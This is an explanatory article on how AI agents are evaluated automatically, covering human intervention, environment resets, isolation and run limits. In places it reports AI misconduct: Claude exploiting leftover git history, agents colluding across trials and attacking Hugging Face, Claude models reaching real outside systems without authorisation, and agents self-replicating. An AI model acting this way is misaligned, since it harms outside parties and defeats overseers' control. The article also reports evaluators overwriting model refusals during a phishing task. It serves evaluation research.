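# Evaluating AI agents without human intervention: environment resets, time limits, success criteria and repeated trials

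## What an evaluation run consists of, and which parts run without people

An AI agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, connected to software that carries out actions for it. The model outputs a request to open a file, run a command or press a button. The software does this and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. Developers and outside testers evaluate an agent by giving it a task, letting it work without help until it finishes or runs out of time, and checking what it has done. They then restore everything to its starting state and repeat the test, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

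Testing an agent is more complicated than testing a model on exam questions, which stay the same however many times the model answers them. An agent changes its surroundings as it works, so it can delete a file that the next attempt needs. It can also report that it succeeded when it didn't.

Tests of this kind now supply much of the evidence about what agents can do. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gathered 923,158 records of results from 30 benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks with a scoring method), covering 745 agents and 11,891 tasks. People can't supervise that many attempts, and software now does most of the work. The parts it does vary a good deal from one test to another, and the phrase "without human intervention" does not specify which parts are automated.

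### The parts of a run

Researchers have not agreed on names for the parts of an evaluation run. Krsteski and colleagues complain that benchmarks draw the boundaries between task, environment and grader inconsistently. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking which terms the field should standardise in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance.

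Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates most parts of an evaluation run with an agent that books flights. The *task* is one problem with a defined starting state, an instruction and a success criterion. For the booking agent, the starting state might be a database in which the customer has no reservation, the instruction is the customer's request, and the criterion is that the right reservation exists at the end. A *trial*, or run, is one attempt at the task, from the starting state until the agent stops. The *environment* is everything the agent can read or change during the trial. In this example it is the database and the booking tools; in other tests it is a folder of code, or a table with a lemon and a drawer on it.

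The *agent* is the model together with its *scaffold*, the program that passes the model's chosen actions to the tools and returns the results. Krsteski and colleagues define it as a pair because the same model can score quite differently under another scaffold, so a score also applies to the pair. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 85 professional engineering tasks under seven scaffolds. The best mean score, 50.6%, came from the model Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code scaffold.

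The *harness* is the software that starts trials, enforces limits, keeps records, applies the graders and resets the environment. Many engineers also call the scaffold a harness; Anthropic uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the software described here. The word also has both meanings in robotics. In *From Rollout to Reset*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish their harness, which wraps a robot's control program to measure it, from some recent "harnesses" that wrap one to steer it.

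A trial produces a *transcript*, the full record of the model's outputs, actions and observations, and an *outcome*, the state of the environment at the end. For example, the transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A *grader* (a test, a program, another model or a person) applies the success criterion to the transcript, the outcome or both.

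One task can have many graders. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work in the *Messier* collection, has 60,187 checks for 1,000 tasks. In the notation of Krsteski and colleagues, a task $T = (I, s_0)$ consists of an instruction $I$ and a starting state $s_0$, with the graders attached to it. Grader $v_i$ gives trial $\tau$ a result $r_i = v_i(\tau)$, and a scoring rule $f$ combines the results into one verdict, $S = f(r_1, \ldots, r_N)$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *pass rate* is the share of trials with $S = 1$.

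A harness runs these parts in a cycle. It sets the environment to the starting state, starts the agent and sends the instruction. The agent acts and observes repeatedly until it signals that it has finished, reaches a limit or something breaks. A trial that runs out of time is called a *timeout*. The graders then evaluate the trial. Before the next trial, the harness performs a *reset*, which returns the environment to the starting state (or to a new one drawn from a permitted set).

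### Four places where a person may step in

People can take part in this cycle by helping the agent while it works, restoring the environment between trials, grading the result, or handling faults such as a crashed tool or a run that never ends. A test's designers can honestly describe it as having "no human intervention" even if it removes people from only one of these four tasks.

An early study used people in all four parts. For the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents from the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time and gave each one 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The researchers describe the agents as operating autonomously, without help from the human overseers.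 Yet each task came with written instructions for a person to set up the environment, step in to simulate certain events, and classify the result as complete, partially complete or not complete.

The overseers also reviewed many actions with side effects during the runs before letting them go ahead. In the phishing task, the plan was for them to redirect the agent's emails to their own addresses and answer as the student would. They repaired faults in the web-browsing tool. When a model refused to go on, they replaced "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence saying it would make a plan, and let it continue from there. They did this ten times in one run of the phishing task, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

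The method is defensible because Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure what the agents were able to do, whatever their inclination, and the sentences substituted for refusals gave the agents no information about the task. Still, an agent left alone might have stopped at its first refusal. The study measured what the agents could do once somebody had removed their reluctance, which is not what a reader would expect from the plain meaning of "autonomously".

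An evaluation can also measure how much help an agent needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts the tasks with no user involved. If it reaches a set pass rate on all the main tasks, it earns the highest of five autonomy levels. If not, the evaluators look for the least user involvement that gets it over the threshold and record what the user did. Because the user may be a second AI agent, a test can run without people and still give the agent plenty of help. Evaluators therefore need to state separately whether a run was unassisted and whether it was unattended.

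Restoring the environment is usually the easiest step to automate when the environment is software, because a program can delete the used copy and start a new one. A conventional robot test, by contrast, needs a person present throughout to supervise the robot, put the objects back between trials and score the performance, according to *AutoEval* (2025). *AutoEval* replaces that person with a trained model that judges success, a second robot control program that undoes what the first one did, and fault detection that calls for a human when something goes wrong.

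Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with several steps, such as opening a drawer, putting a lemon in it and closing it again, where a robot can stop partway in many different states. Over 100 trials, resetting by hand took 100 interventions and 88 minutes of an operator's time. Their system, HALTER, needed 25 interventions, or one every four trials, and 24 minutes of operator time. An *AutoEval*-style system needed 46 interventions on the same tasks. HALTER reduced the operator's work but made the evaluation slower, as the average cycle grew from 53 seconds to 121. It checks its own resets and alerts an operator when a check fails, and it correctly judged whether the scene was back in order 91% of the time.

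People now rarely grade individual runs. Of the 30 benchmarks in the *Messier* collection, only one, a set of web-navigation tasks called OnlineMind2Web, relies on human graders. The rest use scripts, exact matching or a language model as judge. People still contribute before and after the automatic grading. For about half of the tasks in *PLE*, practising engineers wrote the criteria in advance, an average of about 21 per task, and a language model marks each finished document against them. Anthropic's engineers do not take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation in detail and read some of the transcripts. Checking a grader by sampling transcripts takes much less work than grading every trial, but people still have to do it, and a report that mentions only the automatic grader omits this work.

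Handling faults is the hardest part to run without people, because nobody can write a rule for a breakdown that nobody has foreseen. *MatHarness* (2026) reports 13,679 tool calls and 16 human interventions in one materials science project that an agent carried out over several weeks. In one episode, a physics simulation kept restarting from a damaged file and failing immediately. It occupied an expensive processor the whole time, so a simple check that the processor was busy found nothing wrong. Once the cause was known, the fix became a standing rule that the system could apply by itself. A total count of interventions combines one-time fixes like this with work that recurs in every new run, such as approving every risky action, as the METR overseers did.

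Handling faults also includes deciding which runs to count, and a person making that decision can change the score without changing the agent. Someone who repeats failed runs when they find a glitch, but never checks the successful runs for glitches, will raise the pass rate. To prevent this, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) registered in advance a rule to report every run whose start message had been sent, and not to exclude or repeat any run after seeing its result. Five runs counted under the rule, and a pilot did not.

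### One protocol in full: the Fudan self-replication study

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes its procedure in enough detail to show who did what. It tested whether an agent could create a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on another machine it had access to. AI companies and many governments treat this ability as a warning sign, since an agent that can copy itself is harder to shut down. A smaller study by the same group a few months earlier, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), ran two models ten times each. One model succeeded nine times and the other five.

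The 2025 study widened this to 32 models from nine families, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and models from the French company Mistral. They ranged in size from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). The researchers chose models that anyone can download, because an agent cannot copy its own model from a company's server. All came out between May 2024 and January 2025, so the results describe the open models of early 2025, which are far behind the agents that Han and colleagues tested in late 2026.

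Each model ran inside the same scaffold, which let it send commands to the computer, read messages from programs running in the background, and declare the task finished. The environment was a server that the program Docker divided into containers, sealed compartments that behave much like separate computers. The agent started in one container, and the copy had to end up running in another. Changes inside a container do not affect the host machine, and a used container is easy to discard and replace with a fresh one.

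In each trial, the researcher sent the agent an instruction that stated the goal but gave no procedure for reaching it. The agent then worked alone for at most 2 hours if its model had more than 30 billion parameters, and at most 40 minutes otherwise. Larger models had more time mainly because their files take longer to transfer. The trial succeeded if the copied model's server and the copied agent program were both running in the second container and the copy answered a tester's greeting. Afterwards the researcher stopped and removed both containers, created a new first container, started the agent in it and sent the instruction again. Each model had ten trials, for a total of 320.

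Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in 70% of their trials, although the first has nearly four times as many parameters as the second. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Success rates rose with the models' scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.69. The paper is inconsistent about the number of successful systems, giving eleven in its abstract and main results but nine in its closing discussion. Ten trials also leave a wide margin of error around each rate, and one success in ten is a lenient standard. But chance doesn't explain a 70% success rate, and even the lower count would contradict the view, which Pan and colleagues attribute to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that AI systems were still far from this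 ability.

People stepped in at three of the four places where a person can. A researcher removed and recreated the containers, a researcher ended the agent's main process when a trial reached its time limit, and a tester sent the greeting on which the verdict depended. In this study, "no human intervention" describes only the fourth place, the agent's own work between receiving the instruction and stopping.

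That use of the phrase is defensible, because none of these acts helped the agent and a short script could have performed them all without changing any result. The overseers in the METR study, by contrast, acted during trials, and removing them would have changed what the agents did next. This distinction between acts inside and outside the trial matters for claims about an agent's ability, but both kinds count equally in claims about the cost of running a test a thousand times. Pan and colleagues object that most evaluation reports from large companies do not disclose the human effort involved, and to their credit, their own paper names the researcher and the tester at each step.

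The description of when a trial ends is ambiguous. In the overview of the experiments, a trial ends when the agent claims to have finished or time runs out (the claim rule). In the detailed methods, it ends when the agent meets the success criterion or time runs out (the criterion rule). Suppose an agent has its copy running after twenty minutes but keeps working. Under the criterion rule, the trial has already ended in success, but under the claim rule it continues, and the agent may break what it has built. This is plausible, since one agent in the 2024 study shut down the model server it was running on because it suspected a conflict between programs. If an agent instead claims success too soon, the trial ends immediately as a failure under the claim rule, while the criterion rule could give the agent the remaining time to fix the problem.

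In both cases the criterion rule is more generous. The difference is probably small, because in the paper's process the agent contacts its copy to check that it is alive before declaring itself finished, so it should usually declare this at about the time it succeeds. But the criterion includes an answer to the tester's greeting, so the criterion rule would require someone to keep sending greetings while the agent was still working.

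## Resetting the environment between trials

After each trial in the Fudan study, a researcher reset the environment by removing both containers and creating a new one, so that every attempt started in the same state. A flight-booking test likewise needs an identical database for each trial. A robot test usually varies object positions deliberately, so its reset has to produce a new arrangement of the same kind.

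Evaluators reset the environment between trials so that the pass rate estimates a single probability of success. An evaluator runs $n$ trials of a task, records each as $S_i = 1$ (success) or $0$ (failure), and reports the pass rate $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i$ as an estimate of $p$, the agent's probability of success. The estimate is sound if every trial has the same probability $p$. Its usual margin of error also requires independent trials, meaning that one trial's result does not change the probabilities in the next. Without a reset, trial $i$ starts from the state trial $i-1$ left and has its own probability $p_i$. The pass rate then estimates the average of the $p_i$, which depends on how many trials the evaluator ran and what happened in them.

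Two invented examples show how large the error can be. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time from a clean start, but 90% of the time once an earlier success has left behind a solution it can find. The chance that none of the first $i-1$ trials succeeded is $0.7^{\,i-1}$, so the chance that trial $i$ succeeds is $p_i = 0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.7^{\,i-1}$, and the expected pass rate over ten trials is 71%. Now suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time from a clean start, but each trial has a separate 10% chance of breaking something that all later trials need. Then $p_i = 0.9^i$, and the expected pass rate over ten trials is 59%. More trials normally improve an estimate, but here they make it worse because a shrinking share of them begin from a clean start. Leftovers can also make trials succeed or fail together, so that ten trials give less information than ten independent ones.

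### What a careless reset leaves behind

Resetting the environment requires more than deleting the files the last agent wrote. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history from previous trials. Git, a version control system, records the changes saved to a project, so an earlier agent's work can remain in the history after its files are deleted. A proper reset removes this kind of advantage, but it can't remove a shortcut built into the task itself. Anthropic doesn't report how much the scores rose.

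State left over from earlier trials can also lower scores. If those trials have filled the disk, later ones may fail whatever the agent does, and the failures will look like the agent's own.

Databases and user accounts need restoring as well. WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks for web agents, run their own shopping sites and forums. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) points out that an agent can edit a user's profile on these sites, and the next agent will find the edited version unless the harness restores the server.

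Running programs are easier to overlook than files. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, divides an environment's state into the file system and the memory of running processes. A web server that one agent started may still occupy the network port that the next agent's server needs, even if every file has been restored. Some scaffolds also save the agent's notes or past conversations, and if the harness replaces the environment but keeps those, the next trial is no longer a first attempt.

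A harness cannot undo some changes, such as an agent sending a real email. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, points out that restoring an earlier version of a program does not restore databases, outside services or the objects around a robot.

A faulty starting state can also cause a false fail, in which a trial is graded as a failure though the agent did the task. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that runs seven existing agent benchmarks under one harness. For tasks that change the environment, it replays a reference solution from the starting state and compares the result with the state the agent produced. If the database still holds a reservation from an earlier trial, an agent that does everything right will end in a state that doesn't match the reference.

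Published descriptions often don't make clear whether a benchmark avoids these problems. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) compares the reset documentation of several benchmarks. Some are clearly documented as reinitialising the database or clearing the containers between runs. Another has a self-contained environment, but no source reports a check that everything relevant was restored. For another, the container reset is explicit, but the evidence about state outside the container is weaker. These gaps in documentation don't show that leftover state affected the scores, but they leave readers unable to rule it out.

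### Fresh containers, snapshots and undoing changes

The most thorough method is to discard the used environment and start a new one. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple's desktop system, launches a new container for every task. The virtual machine inside it (a simulated computer) boots from a base image that all tasks share, but writes its changes to a separate layer, which is called copy-on-write. It is ready within 30 seconds. A setup script then creates the files, opens the applications and fills the databases that the task requires. After grading, the harness destroys the container and the layer with it. Because the base image never changed, nobody has to work out what the agent did and undo it. The main drawbacks are the startup time and the repeated setup. A fresh container can still differ from the last one if it downloads software as it starts, because that software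 may have changed, as happened after the tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 were built.

Snapshots avoid repeated setup because the harness prepares the environment once, saves its state and restores that state before each trial. According to the comparison in *DeltaBox*, common file-system snapshots take 10 to 100 milliseconds to save and at most a second to restore, but they omit running processes. Snapshots from Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, take 120 to 700 milliseconds to restore and include the processes but not the file system. An evaluator who needs both must save them at the same moment, or the running programs will try to use files that are no longer there. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote state, with one set of commands to save, restore or branch an agent's local and remote environment together.

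The remaining option is to undo the agent's changes by deleting the new files, restoring the edited ones and canceling the reservation. This doesn't require a copy of the environment, but it does require a complete list of what the agent changed, and the git example shows how easily such a list can miss something. *DeltaBox* describes agent frameworks whose rollback reverses only file edits, so the running processes no longer match the files. Recovering the correct process state then requires replaying every earlier action.

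*AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents on reasoning tasks, includes a reset operation in every environment's definition, because otherwise later tasks could inherit hidden state and the results would depend on task order. A reset can restore a file-system snapshot, clear temporary directories, restart services or recreate the task's own state. These methods differ a lot in how thoroughly they reset the environment. Clearing temporary directories removes only what the agent put there, so a statement that a harness "resets between tasks" means little unless it names the method. When a fresh copy of the environment is available, there is little reason to undo changes instead.

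### Trials that run at the same time

A reset keeps one trial from affecting the next. *Isolation* is the broader condition that no trial can affect any other trial, including one running at the same time, or anything outside its own environment. Trials in separate new containers are still not isolated if they log in to the same account or compete for the same memory. Anthropic's engineers warn that trials that fail because of the same memory limit are not independent, even if each container started clean. UniACE runs each task in a separate copy of its stored environment, so the agent's changes do not affect the original.

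Some web benchmarks don't reset the environment before every task. *BrowserGym* automates a procedure that restores the WebArena servers before the next agent begins, so changes made by one agent don't affect another, but they can still affect that agent's later tasks. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) uses a similar compromise for agents that adapt as they work. It runs 108 WebArena tasks in three rounds, restores the sites at the start of each round, and shuffles the tasks into an order that is the same for every run. Every agent therefore gets the tasks in the same order, but each can still change the sites in different ways during a round. The smartphone tasks in the same study avoid this problem because the harness restores the device before every task.

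Two disclosures in 2026 described tests whose isolation had failed. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent should have worked separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so the trials no longer measured individual agents. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from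 the internet as intended would have prevented the incidents. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the material containing the fourth incident, which suggests that it is hard to confirm afterwards that isolation held.

### Live websites and stored copies

An evaluator can't reset the public web. Pages change or disappear between trials, and a form that an agent submits may reach a real business. One solution is to build replacement websites. *VisualWebArena* (2024) supplies all its websites as applications that the evaluator hosts, to make evaluations reproducible. *WebAnything* (2026) does this on a larger scale, packaging local versions of websites with fixed initial data and a reset function. Pages within a site share state, so something the agent saves on one page affects what it sees on the next. Restoring the initial data resets the whole site.

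For tasks that consist mainly of searching and reading, stored snapshots of pages may be enough. Zhu and colleagues ran two such benchmarks under one harness, once with live web access and once with stored pages. They tested two models on each:

| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
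| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Every score was higher with stored pages than on the live web. The transcripts suggest this was partly because reference pages had disappeared, sites that block automated visitors returned empty or garbled text, and advertisements and boilerplate used up the models' token budgets. Qwen3-30B-A3B read about 127,000 tokens per task on the live web and 17,000 from stored pages.

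Zhu and colleagues rightly warn against attributing the differences to an unstable web. They built the store by collecting the benchmarks' official reference sources and checking the content by hand, so an agent searches a small, clean collection chosen because it holds the evidence. Finding the right page on the open web is a large part of the original task, and the stored version makes it easier.

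Switching from the live web to stored pages also changes the gaps between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash led Qwen3-30B-A3B by 46.5 points on the live web but by only 19.5 with stored pages, while GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama-3.1-70B grew from 4.3 points to 35. These are older models, and newer ones may cope better with broken pages, but evaluators still face the same choice. Stored pages give every trial the same conditions, whereas a live test is closer to what a user will experience but produces a score that depends partly on when it was run.

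### Tasks in which memory should persist

An evaluation of whether an agent learns from experience can't erase everything between tasks, so the evaluator has to decide which state belongs to the agent and which to the environment. In *One Rollout Is All You Get*, the agents keep what they have learned between rounds, while the websites return to their initial state. An improvement in the second round can then come from the agent's adaptation, but not from work it left on the server in the first.

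*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* describes a benchmark in which some tasks extend over several sessions. Each task runs in its own temporary container, and state persists between its sessions. The whole series of sessions is therefore one trial, and the environment is reset only when the series ends. Counting each session as a separate trial would overstate the sample size.

Carrying experience forward doesn't always help. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Rodionov had agents explore mazes, either separately or after a series of seven tutorial mazes. Scores depended on whether the agent completed the maze and how few actions it used. The tutorials lowered scores for agents built on GPT-5.5 at both settings of reasoning effort. For the later GPT-5.6-sol, the tutorials helped at the lower of its two settings and had smaller, mixed effects at the higher one. So an evaluator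 who finds that memory persisted by accident can't assume that it raised the scores, or correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

The agent may also be able to reset the environment during a trial, which makes the test easier. Li and colleagues report results from Embodied First Exam, a benchmark in which coding agents control simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra, seeing only what the robot's sensors recorded, succeeded in 28% of the default tests. When it could reset without limit and return to saved states, it succeeded in 53%. In about two thirds of those successes it started from a saved state, so it could retry a hard stage without repeating the earlier ones. Real hardware has no saved states, and a 53% success rate obtained this way is weak evidence of how a robot would perform with only one attempt.

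### Resetting a real scene: AutoEval

A physical scene can't be restored from a copy, so a person or a machine has to put the objects back. One evaluation of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work. *AutoEval* automates this work for inexpensive robot arms at three stations, which hold a drawer, a toy sink with a plastic eggplant, and a cloth. The program being tested, called a *policy*, turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

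Before testing begins, the researchers train two components for each scene, one of which is a success classifier. An operator steers the arm by remote control for under ten minutes and saves about 1,000 images of successful and unsuccessful endings. The researchers use these to train a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They use the model only once it is right more than 95% of the time. Until then, they collect more images of the kinds it gets wrong and retrain it.

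The other component is a reset policy. The operator records 50 to 100 demonstrations of restoring the scene, which takes less than two hours, and the researchers train an existing robot model to imitate them. The demonstrations start from where both failed and successful attempts ended, because a failed attempt can leave the eggplant almost anywhere. The reset policy must work more than 95% of the time. A fixed script is reliable enough for closing the drawer.

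In each trial, the policy under test acts for a set number of steps (70 for the drawer tasks, 80 for the cloth and 100 for the sink). The success classifier then grades the final image, and the reset policy restores the scene. Another classifier checks the restored scene, and the reset policy runs again if the reset failed. Throughout the trial, software keeps the arm inside a boundary, limits the force of its motors and restarts any that stop. If the reset fails about three times in a row, or a fault persists after restarting, the system messages an on-call operator.

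The researchers compared the results with trials that people ran and graded. They tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials for each combination and method. The success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match. A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, captures how badly the automatic results disturb the ranking of the policies. Let $H_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ in the human-run trials, and let $V_{ij} = |H_i - H_j|$ if the two methods disagree about the order of policies $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

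$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}.$$

The measure is 0 when the rankings agree. AutoEval scored 0.015, so when it put two policies in the wrong order, their true rates were usually close.

This is good agreement, although the averages overstate it a little. In 13 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, people counted no successes, a result that an automatic system can match fairly easily. Most of the disagreement in ranking came from the cloth-folding task. One policy, Open π0, folded the cloth in 3 of 50 human-run trials, but AutoEval counted 12 successes in its own 50. Some of that difference may be chance, but it moved the policy from fourth place to second.

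A simulator is easy to reset because software can return every object to its exact position, but its results matched those of the human-run trials less closely. OpenVLA closed the real drawer in 46 of 50 human-run trials and the simulated drawer in 2 of 50.

In a 24-hour run with the two drawer tasks, AutoEval completed about 850 trials and needed human help three times. The researchers estimate that this took three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours to run the same number of trials by hand, a saving of more than 99%. The estimate allows one minute per intervention and leaves out the one to three hours people spend setting up each task. The saving is still large with setup included, but it depends heavily on the task, and a drawer taped to a table is among the easiest physical objects to reset. On the multi-step tasks of Jiang and colleagues, a system of the same type needed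 human help far more often.

When the automatic reset does fail, it can cause a false pass, meaning that a trial is graded as a success though the policy did not do the task. The researchers examined 50 trials of putting the eggplant in the sink and found three such errors. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous trial, a policy that does nothing will pass. This suggests a simple test for any reset, in software or hardware: running a trial with an agent that takes no action and confirming that it fails. The researchers instead propose that a person look through the report on 50 trials, which takes one or two minutes, remove the trials that began from a failed reset and correct the grades.

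### What a physical reset cannot restore

A robot's performance can change during a long evaluation even if the objects are reset after every trial. AutoEval tested one policy in nine batches of 50 trials over about 11 hours. The success rate was similar across the first seven batches but fell after roughly eight hours, which AutoEval attributes to overheating motors. The system now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

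The objects can wear as well. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues had a robot hang an oven mitt on a hook several hundred times in a day. The policy stayed the same, but its success rate fell significantly, then recovered after the mitt had been left untouched for several hours. The researchers suspect that constant handling gradually deformed the mitt. If an evaluator had tested one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the change in the mitt would have made the first policy look better by comparison. Alternating between the policies would spread this effect across both.

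Some trials end in a state that the robot cannot reset by itself. In one experiment, a mitt became stuck under its hook or fell out of the robot's reach about once in every 100 trials, so the researchers tied a string to it that the robot could use to pull it back. Without such a fix, even a 1% failure rate means that a person has to watch every trial to catch the one that needs help.

A reset policy is only useful if restoring the scene is easier than the task. For example, a robot can undo a careful sock fold by flinging the sock across the table. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes other cases where the reset is almost as complicated as the task, and uses a pool of policies that reset the scene for one another. One policy inserts an object and another removes it, so each task ends in a valid starting state for the other. This keeps the robots busy and varies the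 starting positions, but it also makes each policy's starting states depend on how the other finished, which is a drawback for evaluators.

Li and colleagues also describe an experiment that allows no reset. In SlowLab, an agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year and then recommends a climate policy. Nobody can rerun the season, so a study of three agents got its repeated trials from 48 sites that the agents had not seen before. Each site adds a trial under new conditions, so an evaluator learns more about how far an agent's success generalises than about how reliably it would repeat a result at one site.

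### Resets that make the test easier

Even a reset that never fails can change what a test measures. A task with varied starting states has a success rate of $\sum_s \rho(s)\,p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the agent's probability of success from state $s$ and $\rho(s)$ is how often that state occurs. The reset policy determines $\rho$ during testing, and the result may differ from the distribution the task calls for. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time when an eggplant lies in the middle of the table and 40% when it lies near the edge. If the task calls for both positions equally often, the robot's success rate is 65%. A reset policy that returns the eggplant to the middle nine times in ten will raise the measured rate to 85%.

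Li and colleagues object in the same way, but in general terms, that a reset that restores only convenient states keeps trials running but removes the states in which a program most needs testing. This bias is easy to introduce by accident, since positions that are easy for the reset policy to reach may also be easy for the policy under test. AutoEval plots the eggplant's starting positions in three runs of 50 trials and finds much the same spread each time. This consistency supports comparisons between policies, but it doesn't show that the spread matches the intended one. The paper reports only that the starting positions roughly cover the intended spread.

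Designers also alter scenes to make them easier to reset. AutoEval taped the drawer and the cloth to the table and covered the sink with plastic wrap so that the gripper would not jam. These precautions are sensible for a robot that runs overnight, but they also prevent some of the accidents that a poor policy would cause in a kitchen.

The choice of task can have a larger effect. Mirchandani and colleagues set out to study laundry folding, but its starting states were too varied to reset. They switched to folding a single sock, then to the oven mitt when they couldn't grade the folds reliably, and finally to rigid objects because the mitt kept changing shape. They conclude that fully automatic data collection is realistic only for rigid-object tasks with easy, safe resets, such as picking things up, inserting them or opening drawers. Success rates from automatic robot tests therefore cover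 only tasks that the robot can also undo, which leaves out many household tasks.

Software has a milder version of the problem. A fresh container gives every agent a clean machine, but a user may ask for help with a project that a person or another agent has left half finished. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests this case by letting one agent work on a programming task for up to eight hours, then starting another agent from the state it leaves. Two people review each candidate state, and the collection has 198 states from 111 tasks. For tasks from Terminal-Bench, *SWE-Residual* replays the first agent's actions in a fresh environment and saves the result, including the programs that are still running. The harness restores the half-finished work before each trial, so every agent under test starts from the same state.

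## Limits on a run: clock time, steps, tokens and money

An agent that never declares itself finished could keep working forever, so the harness stops any trial that reaches a set limit. Evaluators limit clock time, steps, tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) or money, and often more than one of these. Each limit makes the score depend on something besides the agent's ability to do the task.

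### What each kind of limit measures

A clock limit stops a trial after a set number of minutes or hours. How much an agent can do in that time depends on how fast the model's provider returns its outputs, which varies with the hardware and the number of other customers using it. The same agent can therefore time out on a busy afternoon and succeed that night. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, doesn't report how long agents take.

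A step limit, or turn cap, caps how many outputs the model can produce. Server speed doesn't affect it, but agents differ in how much they do in one step. One agent may write a script that edits fifty files at once, while another edits them one at a time and reaches a 50-step limit before it has tested anything.

A token limit reflects the amount of computation more closely, but it penalises agents that write a lot. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit layout design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average and used 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 and used 34.5 million. A limit of 15 million tokens would not affect a typical GPT-6 Astra run but would stop a typical GLM-5.3 run less than halfway through.

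Evaluators also have to decide which tokens count. Many scaffolds send the whole transcript back to the model at every step, so the model processes its early steps repeatedly. If each step adds $c$ tokens to the transcript, $n$ steps process about $c(1 + 2 + \ldots + n) = c\,n(n+1)/2$ tokens, which grows with the square of the number of steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, a 50-step limit corresponds to 473,000 tokens and a 250-step limit to 16 million, which is 34 times the tokens for five times the steps. Reprocessing the transcript probably explains much of this difference.

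A money limit caps the total price of tokens and any paid tools. It suits a buyer, but prices change. If a provider halves its price, the same agent gets twice as many tokens under the same limit, and its score may rise even though the agent has not improved. Rankings can also change with the size of the limit. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) compared 12 agents on 48 computer science research tasks, and the leading agent depended on the cost budget per run.

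Few published results describe these limits in enough detail for a reader to account for their effect. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on the benchmarks they studied. They found no token limit in 69% of the sources, no time limit in 77%, no step limit in 93% and no cost limit in 93%. Some of those tests may have had no such limit, but a reader can't tell. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a score on the hacking benchmark Cybench without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

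### A timeout is an incomplete observation

A timeout lowers the pass rate as much as a wrong answer does, but it shows only that the agent had not succeeded by the time limit. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Similarly, if a medical study ends while a patient is still alive, researchers know only that the patient lived at least that long.

Let $T$ be the budget at which an agent would first succeed in a trial, with $T = \infty$ if it never would. The score at a limit $b$ is $F(b) = P(T \le b)$, and after a timeout we know only that $T > b$. Since $F$ cannot fall as $b$ grows, the score at one limit is a lower bound on the score at any larger one. This bound is close to the agent's best score if $F$ has stopped rising by $b$, but may be far below it if $F$ is still rising.

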